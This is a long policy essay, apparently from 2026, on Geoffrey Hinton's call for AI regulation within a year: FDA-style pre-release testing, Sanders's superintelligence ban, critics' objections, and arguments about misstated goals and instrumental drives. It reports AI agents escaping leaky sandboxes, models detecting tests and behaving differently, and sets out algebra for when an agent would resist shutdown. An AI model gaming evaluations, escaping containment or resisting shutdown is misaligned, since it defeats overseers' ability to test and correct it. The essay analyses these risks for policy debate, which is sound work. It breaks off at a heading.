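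The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the limits work. If they do nothing, confidence in the one-year deadline doesn't matter, and if they drive development to less careful companies or countries, they make things worse. Hinton's authority also helps least on this question, since he told the Canadian senators that he was "a complete amateur at policy".

The example also assumes that limits written next year would be no better than limits written now. Suppose an extra year of study produced limits that removed 13% of the risk instead of 10%. Acting now would reduce the risk by $10 trillion. Waiting would reduce it by $10.4 trillion on average, even with a 20% chance of being too late, so a fairly small improvement in the law would justify the delay. Waiting loses this advantage if Congress can pass a law now and improve it next year. So Hinton's deadline is a much better argument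 for a law that Congress can easily revise than for one that would be hard to undo.

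## What Congress was asked to do: test models first, or ban superintelligence

Hinton and Tegmark want to require AI developers to have independent evaluators test a model before releasing it. Sanders, who invited them to brief the Senate, wants to ban superintelligence and to pause work on the most advanced AI in the meantime. He announced his bill on September 3, before the briefing, but nobody has reported whether it came up there.

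### An FDA for AI

Hinton described the testing proposal most fully on October 6, in the podcast interview that Huxiu summarised. Developers of frontier models would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a medicine, and someone else would check the evidence. According to Huxiu, the idea came up at the senators' briefing and Hinton agreed with it, so it may not have been his. Tegmark could well have raised it, since he asked for an "FDA for AI" in the interview that Cirrone reported three days later. By October 8 the business press was presenting the plan as Hinton's, for example in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

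Hinton also said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he acknowledged that the audience didn't represent all of Congress.

The FDA approves medicines in stages. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the agency a plan for trying it on people. Human trials can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The first trials, usually on 20 to 100 people, are mainly meant to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Later trials, on hundreds and then often thousands of patients, test whether the drug works. The company submits the results, and FDA scientists typically take six to ten months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Because the company has to prove its case, the agency can reject a drug without proving that it is dangerous.

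Hinton hasn't published a detailed design, so the right-hand column of this table is only the most natural translation.

| Part of the system | For a medicine | For an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to start | The FDA reviews the plan before the first human trial | A regulator reviews the plan before training, or before the company's staff use the model |
| Trial | The company gives the drug to volunteers and records the effects | Evaluators try to get the model to break into computers, deceive people or resist shutdown |
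| Standard | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Nobody has agreed on one |
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the developer |
| After approval | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The developer reports incidents, and the regulator can order it to withdraw the model |

In one respect, Hinton is asking for more than the FDA requires. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the agency checks the results. According to Ma, Hinton told The Atlantic that the government must have independent evaluators to test the models.

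A Senate bill from September 2025 gives some idea of what the trial could look like. Under the bill, as summarised in LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and report how likely they are to cause serious incidents. Developers would have to take part and hand over internal materials such as code and training data. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, describes a similar programme within a larger bill and lists loss of control among the incidents to study. Besides measuring and reporting, the FDA can also refuse approval.

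A regulator needs a standard for refusing a model, and this is the hardest part of drug approval to copy. Doctors can count how many patients a painkiller helps or harms when it is taken for its stated use, but a chatbot has countless uses. The disaster Hinton fears most has also never happened, so no trial can measure how often it occurs.

Even for failures that evaluators can observe, a clean test record only puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 100,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests. That might be feasible for short questions, because software is much easier to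 test in bulk than medicine, but not for tasks that take an agent a whole day.

An easier question for a regulator is whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all. If it can't help anyone design a virus, it doesn't matter how often it would agree to. This works only until models gain dangerous abilities, and the summer's incidents showed that some can already hack into other companies' systems. Once a model has such an ability, its developer has to show that its safeguards work.

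Changing the burden of proof could matter more than any single test. At present a company releases a model when it judges the risk acceptable, and critics have to show otherwise. Under an FDA-style rule, the company would have to prove the model safe before releasing it. Hinton says that nobody knows how to keep control of a system much smarter than people, so no developer could prove that such a system was safe. Applied strictly, his rule would keep superintelligence off the market until somebody learned how to control it.

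### Steering wheel or brakes

On September 24, Hinton compared regulation to a car's steering wheel. Ma quotes him as saying that the purpose of regulation is "not to stop people developing things", or to stop them getting rich by doing so. Sanders had used a car to make the opposite point the day before, when he introduced his bill. He said that when people are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, quotes his statement in full. There is no sign that Hinton was replying to him.

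Pre-release testing is only partly like a steering wheel. It steers development, because companies will build models that can pass the tests. But it also makes every developer wait for results, and those whose models fail have to stop. Drug approval similarly guides the industry as a whole while delaying each new drug and blocking those that fail.

Hinton said the companies' offers to slow down voluntarily were better than nothing but not good enough. Ma doesn't report why, but Hinton's earlier remarks in Ottawa and Chicago about the companies' power suggest that he doesn't trust them to restrain themselves.

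The sponsors of the ban also distrust voluntary promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists some of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, if they outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. That is an opponent's verdict, but the promises have an obvious weakness, since each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

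Testing might identify a model that would harm people, but it can't make that model safe. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares about people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts because he thinks people won't be able to keep much smarter machines submissive. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but she wants it to thrive and wouldn't choose to lose that wish even if she could. Hinton hopes that an AI able to rewrite itself would likewise choose to keep its concern for people.

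He made the same point to The Atlantic without comparing AI to a mother. People might be safer, he said, if a more intelligent AI's main concern were their well-being, but at present its main concern is whatever goal they give it. He added that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people out of the way when its mission required it. Mothers also overrule their children, so an AI that cared for people as a mother does might keep them alive and well without leaving them in charge.

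Congress could fund research on this idea, but it can't yet sensibly require companies to install an instinct that nobody knows how to build. A regulator would also struggle to check for it, because an AI that only acts as if it cares about people may give the same answers in a test as one that does care.

### What a test before release can miss

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can often detect that it is being tested, as Coxon warned when he left Anthropic. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then act differently in use.

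Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

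AI evaluators can copy the road test by using realistic work as test material and by continuing to check a model after its release. With access to its internal workings, they can also look for signs that it has recognised a test. These measures reduce the problem, but the 3/*n* calculation still holds only if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A pass should therefore count for less than a successful drug trial. A failure is still informative because it shows that the model can do something dangerous, so pre-release testing is better at catching bad models than at certifying good ones.

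The timing of the tests is a more serious problem for Hinton. OpenAI's agents escaped before a product launch. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that more than 1,000 of them got onto the internet on their own and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Companies also use AI to build AI. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A company could use its best model this way for months without releasing it, and so without submitting it for testing.

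Hinton shares this worry. On September 28, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Hinton was among the scientists warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. This would happen inside the companies, so a test at the point of release would come too late for the danger that led him to set a deadline.

The FDA comparison can extend to models still in development. A drug company needs the agency's permission before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer, and an AI regulator could likewise review a model before its developer trains it or lets staff use it for research. Hinton's reported remarks don't address this. Such a rule would require much more intrusive supervision than testing finished products, with inspectors regularly inside the companies.

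### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23 with Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

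*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had a broader first definition. It included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that equals human reasoning. By that description, the ban might have covered Astra immediately. Press reports of the bill as introduced use "exceeds" or "beats" instead of "match", which is a stricter threshold.

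A second prohibition covers less capable systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the text closely. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Reason's account and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together identify five of them:

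- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors' summary lists this among the dangerous capabilities that the new agency would require developers to remove. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. The ban on deployment also covers a company's internal use, so it directly addresses the gap in pre-release testing.

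The bill would also immediately pause the development of advanced AI, which Stan reports means systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would take about a month to do that many operations at a typical 40% of their top speed. Large AI companies now have many times as many chips, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded the threshold. Casar is right that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but it would stop much more than the next record-breaking model.

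The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend partly on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This part of Sanders's bill is close to what Hinton and Tegmark want. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

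People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means being dissolved or losing the right to do business.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two people inside the industry who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

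### Would the ban catch AI that people already use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would apply to today's models. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill forbids both abilities. If the press release is accurate, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as the bill took effect. The bill's ban on deceiving humans could cover even more models, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

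This vagueness matters more because the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. An engineer who trained a model knowing that it might greatly speed up AI research could therefore risk prison, even though there is no clear measure of "greatly".

A supporter of the bill can reply that it is meant to catch these systems, because a ban may be impossible to enforce once a superintelligence exists, so the law has to stop developers earlier. That is a good reason to ban some precursors, but a weaker one to ban mere possession of models that millions of people already use. Banning possession also goes well beyond a pause. Reason's objection seems correct about this draft, but Congress could meet much of it by exempting existing models and setting measurable thresholds for the traits.

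In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Reason points out that his first bill uses this term once and never defines it. The narrower approach has some support from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. He doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but considers a closed loop of AI improvement a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence or a computing threshold. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research, and thinks this helps them stay in control. A law could require companies to keep people at particular points in the process, and an inspector could check this more easily than decide whether a machine exceeds human cognition.

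### What if other countries continue?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports that he replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. In that reply, he argued for binding rules at home but didn't explain what would happen if Chinese companies didn't pause too.

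The bill itself goes further and would make an international ban the aim of American policy. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls as one means. Sanders also urged President Trump to negotiate limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Trump was unlikely to take up the idea, having just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". There has also been a call in Britain for a similar ban, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which says that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries.

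The objection matters more for the bill's pause than for its ban. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, so the United States would give up little by banning it, even if other countries refused to join. The ban wouldn't protect Americans from a superintelligence built elsewhere, however. The pause also covers systems that people can still control and that are useful for medicine, business and defence. Other countries could gain a real advantage in those systems, so there is a stronger case for reaching an international agreement before pausing.

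### Where Hinton stands on a ban

In October 2025 Hinton signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. Sanders's ban, by contrast, is permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it.

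Hinton doesn't seem to have publicly endorsed Sanders's bill, and speaking at Sanders's briefing was not an endorsement. Some of his other statements suggest he disagrees with parts of it. In the October 2026 interview, according to Huxiu, he said repeatedly that AI can't really stop and that people shouldn't refuse to use it because of the risks, since it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. After the briefing, he told reporters "We need to slow down", which is closer to the bill's pause, but he didn't say how long a slowdown should last or whether the law should impose it.

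These positions are compatible if Hinton wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe, but wants other AI development to continue under supervision. Then he could accept the bill's approval process and much of its ban, but would find it harder to accept a pause on every new model above 10^25 operations.

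## The case against acting on the deadline

Hinton's opponents disagree widely with one another. President Trump calls the danger a hoax, while officials in his administration review frontier models. Yann LeCun thinks today's AI is too limited to take control of anything. He also thinks the warnings are very bad publicity, whereas other critics believe that companies spread alarm to sell shares. Few of these opponents have addressed the one-year deadline. Most were answering Coxon or the heads of the AI companies, and Trump's best-known remarks came two days before Hinton met the senators.

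### Losing the lead to China

On September 14 Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". In a longer post, he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

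His economic argument is more substantial than the insults. He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He believes the United States leads in the most important technology of the age and that any slowdown would waste that lead. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) notes that stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out, because data centres need so many chips and so much construction material. The cost of a slowdown would therefore extend well beyond the AI companies.

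House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same case more calmly on September 15, the day Rand Paul blocked the kill-switch bill. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said the companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China".

Trump also wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", a narrower claim that deserves more attention than the word "hoax". His administration has used some of that power to temporarily ban one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that a voluntary review process within the Commerce Department has covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If officials can already examine a model and block it, a new law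 would add less than Hinton suggests.

The best answer to this came from Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted a law so that "we know that it's going to be done going forward". A company can withdraw from a voluntary review, and a president who thinks the danger is invented has little reason to insist on one.

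The reviews also make it harder to argue that testing would give China the lead. How much a review slows a company depends on when it happens. Suppose a company produces a new model every four months, and a review takes one month. If the review only delays the public release, the company can train the next model in the meantime, so each model reaches customers a month late but the delay never grows. If the company needs the reviewed model to build the next one, every generation takes five months instead of four, and after 20 months the company has produced four generations instead of five.

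The China argument is therefore weak against tests before release but much stronger against tests before internal use. Hinton's fear that AI will design better AI is a reason for the second kind of test, so his case faces the stronger objection.

Evidence from China supports both sides. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An American pause probably wouldn't persuade Zhipu to wait, but the Party's leaders may be more willing to negotiate limits than Trump's September posts implied.

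### Has Trump changed his mind?

The president mostly hasn't, although one remark in November points the other way. On September 29 he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

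The new name makes some of Trump's later statements easy to misread. On November 6, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026) reported that declaration and his offer to work with states that want to expand the technology. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so he wasn't necessarily endorsing superintelligence in Hinton's sense. The same day, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) described him praising the "riches" AI brings while grassroots opposition grew.

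The exception came on November 20, the day after a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, when Trump said the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. The title of the post by jacquesthibs also quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and China's published record of the meeting adds little. The guardrails may therefore concern weapons more than the companies' research. Even so, an agreement with Xi goes beyond Trump's position in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

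Eight days later Trump (2026) posted about the name again, complaining that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* wouldn't use it, and didn't mention guardrails. He seems to have become more open to a deal with China, but he doesn't seem to have asked Congress for limits on American companies.

### Scientists who think the fear is misplaced

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who isn't deeply worried. In an interview with Fortune two weeks after the Senate briefing, he said OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" when they hacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The agents were meant to be in sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments for testing, but he called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents are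 "totally preventable".

He went further in Seoul on October 12, where the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reports he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, it reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that it doesn't understand the physical world well, and that machines will need a completely new kind of system to predict what will happen around them. He thinks a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields.

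Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, disputes Hinton's argument for superintelligence. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton was amplifying the warnings. Jordan summarised Hinton's argument as the claim that we have worked out how the brain functions, can copy it in silicon as often as we like, and can combine what the copies learn to get exponential growth and then superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible", he said.

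At least one of the claims Jordan disputes is true. Companies routinely train many copies of a network at once and average the adjustments, which is the kind of sharing Hinton described in 2023. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the claim about the brain, since he has said that backpropagation may work better than whatever the brain does. His September argument also relied on AI designing better AI, which Jordan's summary leaves out. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger, because shared learning doesn't by itself produce exponential growth, let alone a machine that beats people at nearly everything.

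LeCun's statements have held up unevenly. His point that current AI cannot control humanity still stands, and Hubinger, who is much more worried, also considers the risk from present models low. But his statement that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge was out of date before he made it. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of a great many proteins that nobody had measured, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

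The exception he allowed for mathematics and software matters even more, because those two fields make up most of AI research, apart from the chips. An AI that is original in both and mediocre in everything else could still speed up its own development. AI development hasn't looked very gradual lately either, judging by how quickly Anthropic has automated its own research.

The leaky sandboxes explain well how the agents got out, but the explanation is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. Models escaped from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the world's richest and most experienced developers. If poor engineering was the cause, someone needs to improve it. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, but a government agency must certify a new type of jet before any airline may carry passengers in it. Jordan compared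 AI companies unfavourably with chemical engineers, who would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get, but governments regulate chemical plants too.

Both scientists therefore give Hinton a decent argument for outside testing, although Jordan dismisses the companies' own calls for regulation as "theater". Their remaining objection is to acting quickly. If superintelligence requires a kind of system that nobody has built yet, Congress may have many years, and it would do better to spend them on ordinary safety standards than on a ban.

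### Who gains from alarm?

Some opponents share Wendy Hall's suspicion that the warnings are partly a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's statement about extinction as a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

A second version of the charge is about competition. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argued in an opinion piece that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted to win by "regulatory capture", in which a company gains so much influence over the regulator that the rules protect it from its rivals. A rule can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If testing a frontier model and documenting the results cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $40 million would spend half.

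Jordan adds that the large American companies might want such protection because businesses are likely to switch to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also suspects that a listed company could use safety as an excuse for missing its targets, telling shareholders that it was working to save humanity.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to political organisers as well as companies. Basu reports that Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. The Daily Wire offered some evidence of coordination, noting that staff at several nonprofits shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes and that an investor in Anthropic helps to fund some of those groups. But people who work on AI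 risk follow the same news and one another, so quick sharing is unsurprising. Someone who has long feared AI might both fund safety groups and invest in the company that seemed most careful. Coxon told Fox that he hadn't coordinated with anyone.

Other opponents provide the best evidence against the marketing theory. LeCun called the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but it is a fair question for anyone who thinks they acted out of greed.

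LeCun himself blames belief more than money. He says many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. He says its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia". Forlini also cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at several leading labs had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. That is good evidence that their fear is sincere, but they could still be wrong.

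The charge fits Hinton least well. He sold his start-up, DNNresearch, to Google in 2013, but he left the company in 2023 and no longer speaks for a developer. He was also giving these warnings more than three years before Anthropic sold shares. He may still have some financial interest in AI. The Canadian AI company Cohere named him as an investor in 2021, and whether he still has that stake or any Google shares doesn't seem to be public. If he does, strict regulation would more likely cost him money than earn him any. He could still enjoy the attention, as Jordan suspects young researchers do when they resign, but nobody can measure that.

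Money also influences the other side, though that doesn't make them wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump on speakerphone that there was too much alarm about AI, and a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to the language models he considers a dead end.

The suspicion is most useful when Congress writes the details of a law. Senators should closely examine any rule a large company has drafted for itself, especially if the company already complies with it. They can also limit the burden to the biggest developers, as a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, does. Even The Daily Wire wrote that the concerns "still should be taken seriously", whatever the motives of those raising them.

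### Bad law and missed dates

The fourth objection is to the deadline itself, and someone who shares all of Hinton's fears could raise it. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the administration's task force on "super intelligence", told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules with unintended consequences. He argued that overly rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. The task force has 120 days to work out its recommendations, so it should report around the end of January 2027, when more than a third of Hinton's year will have passed.

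Congress has written important laws in a hurry before. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later used one of its sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which few of the legislators who voted for it can have expected. That section was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it and only ended the bulk collection in 2015. An expiry date is still a sensible safeguard for an AI law, but Congress can keep extending a temporary power for years.

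Hinton's side can reply that a law doesn't have to contain the technical details. Congress could give an agency the power to test models and let it revise the tests as the technology changes, much as the FDA decides what evidence a new kind of drug requires. That answers most of Kupor's objection to a testing law, but the objection still applies to rules that contain a fixed number, such as the computing threshold in Sanders's pause.

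Hinton has given rushed advice before. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, AI helps to read scans in many hospitals and matches specialists at some narrow tasks. But radiologists also decide which scans to take, carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and answer for mistakes. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, about 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

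Fortunately, hospitals ignored him. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, and roughly 1,000 doctors start each year. If the programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, the first missing class would have been the one finishing in 2022. By 2026 the country would have had about 5,000 fewer radiologists, with no quick way to replace them.

The comparison with his present warning is fair in one respect. Both times, Hinton went from predicting what AI could soon do to advising other people what to do about it, and in 2016 it was the advice that failed. But hospitals, insurers and patients all slowed the spread of AI in radiology, and they have no such say over an AI that a company uses to design its next model. It was also far more dangerous to believe Hinton than to ignore him in 2016, whereas the opposite is true today if all he wants is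 a modest testing law. His advice about radiologists is a good reason to distrust his dates and to avoid drastic measures that depend on them, but it isn't a reason for Congress to do nothing.

There remains the risk to his reputation. If September 2027 arrives and nothing terrible has happened, many people will think he was wrong again, although a quiet year would be weak evidence against him. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that Congress's opportunity will close within the year. Suppose also that if it does close, there is only a 10% chance of visible disaster in the same year, since the harm would usually come later. After a year without disaster, the chance that the opportunity has closed is:

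(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1%

The estimate has barely moved from 10%, so a year of experience would teach people almost nothing about whether he was right.

Amodei's warning of September 12 is easier to check. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Evaluators could test for this ability before any attack by measuring how far agents get against realistic copies of well-defended networks. Hinton could make his deadline more useful by naming in advance an ability or a degree of automation that would mean the time for passing limits was running out.

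## Would an AI harm people without being told to? The carbon dioxide example

Hinton gave his fullest answer to this question in the Atlantic interview of September 24. As Ma retells it, he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them probably wasn't what they had in mind.

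A column that the South Korean outlet iNews24 published on October 1 opens with the same example but leaves out the second half, stopping when the AI decides to eliminate humanity. Told that way, the example sounds like a warning that AI becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter. In Hinton's version, the smarter AI gets this particular question right, so the danger must have another source.

Hinton added that an AI might also act to ensure its own survival so that it can complete its mission. He concluded that even without a bad actor an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This conflates two mechanisms. In the first, people state a goal badly and the AI pursues what they said. In the second, the AI adopts a subgoal, such as staying switched on or gaining control, that would help with almost any goal, even a well-stated one. More intelligence helps with the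 first problem but probably makes the second worse.

### A goal stated badly

Suppose an engineer scores an AI's plans only by how much carbon dioxide they leave in the air. The AI would compare planting forests with killing everyone by that number alone. It could choose to kill everyone without any hostility, because people's survival isn't part of the score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described how a system that optimises only some of the things that matter will often push the others to extremes, because doing so doesn't lower its score.

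Russell was using climate examples years before Hinton's interview. In one, a machine told to reduce carbon dioxide finds that the easiest way is to get rid of the people who produce it. If its owners forbid killing, it persuades people to have fewer children until nobody is left. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagined a system that makes the oceans less acidic through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already popularized the example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips in *Superintelligence* (2014).

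Getting rid of people wouldn't even be a very good way to reduce carbon dioxide. It would stop their emissions, but much of the carbon dioxide they have already released would stay in the air for centuries, and removing it would take machines that people currently build and power. An AI capable of carrying out the plan would probably notice this, so the example is a poor forecast, though it clearly illustrates a badly stated goal.

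### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because systems that seek goals will tend to model how they work, improve and protect themselves, and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, pointing out that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Russell illustrates self-protection with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

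A little algebra shows why the task hardly matters. Say that finishing the task is worth *V* to the agent, that there is a probability *p* that people will switch it off first, and that preventing this costs *c* in the same units. An agent that cares about nothing else will prevent the shutdown whenever

*pV* > *c*

With a 10% chance of being switched off, it would pay up to a tenth of the task's value to stay on, whether the task is cleaning the atmosphere or proofreading a novel. Now suppose that the agent also minds overriding people, and let *h* stand for how much. It will resist only if

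*pV* > *c* + *h*

In this formula, Omohundro's "explicitly counteracted" means that *h* is large enough. The formula also implies that an agent poses little danger of this kind if it will finish in a few seconds, which makes *p* tiny, or if it has no means of preventing a shutdown, which makes *c* effectively infinite.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, dismisses the whole idea. It summarises Omohundro as treating AIs as systems whose goals always justify the means, so that a machine built to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people. Real chess programs don't do this because they choose only among chess moves, which don't include taking over another computer. This limits Omohundro's argument to systems that can choose among actions in the wider world, but an AI agent with a browser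 and a command line is such a system.

### Would a clever AI understand what people meant?

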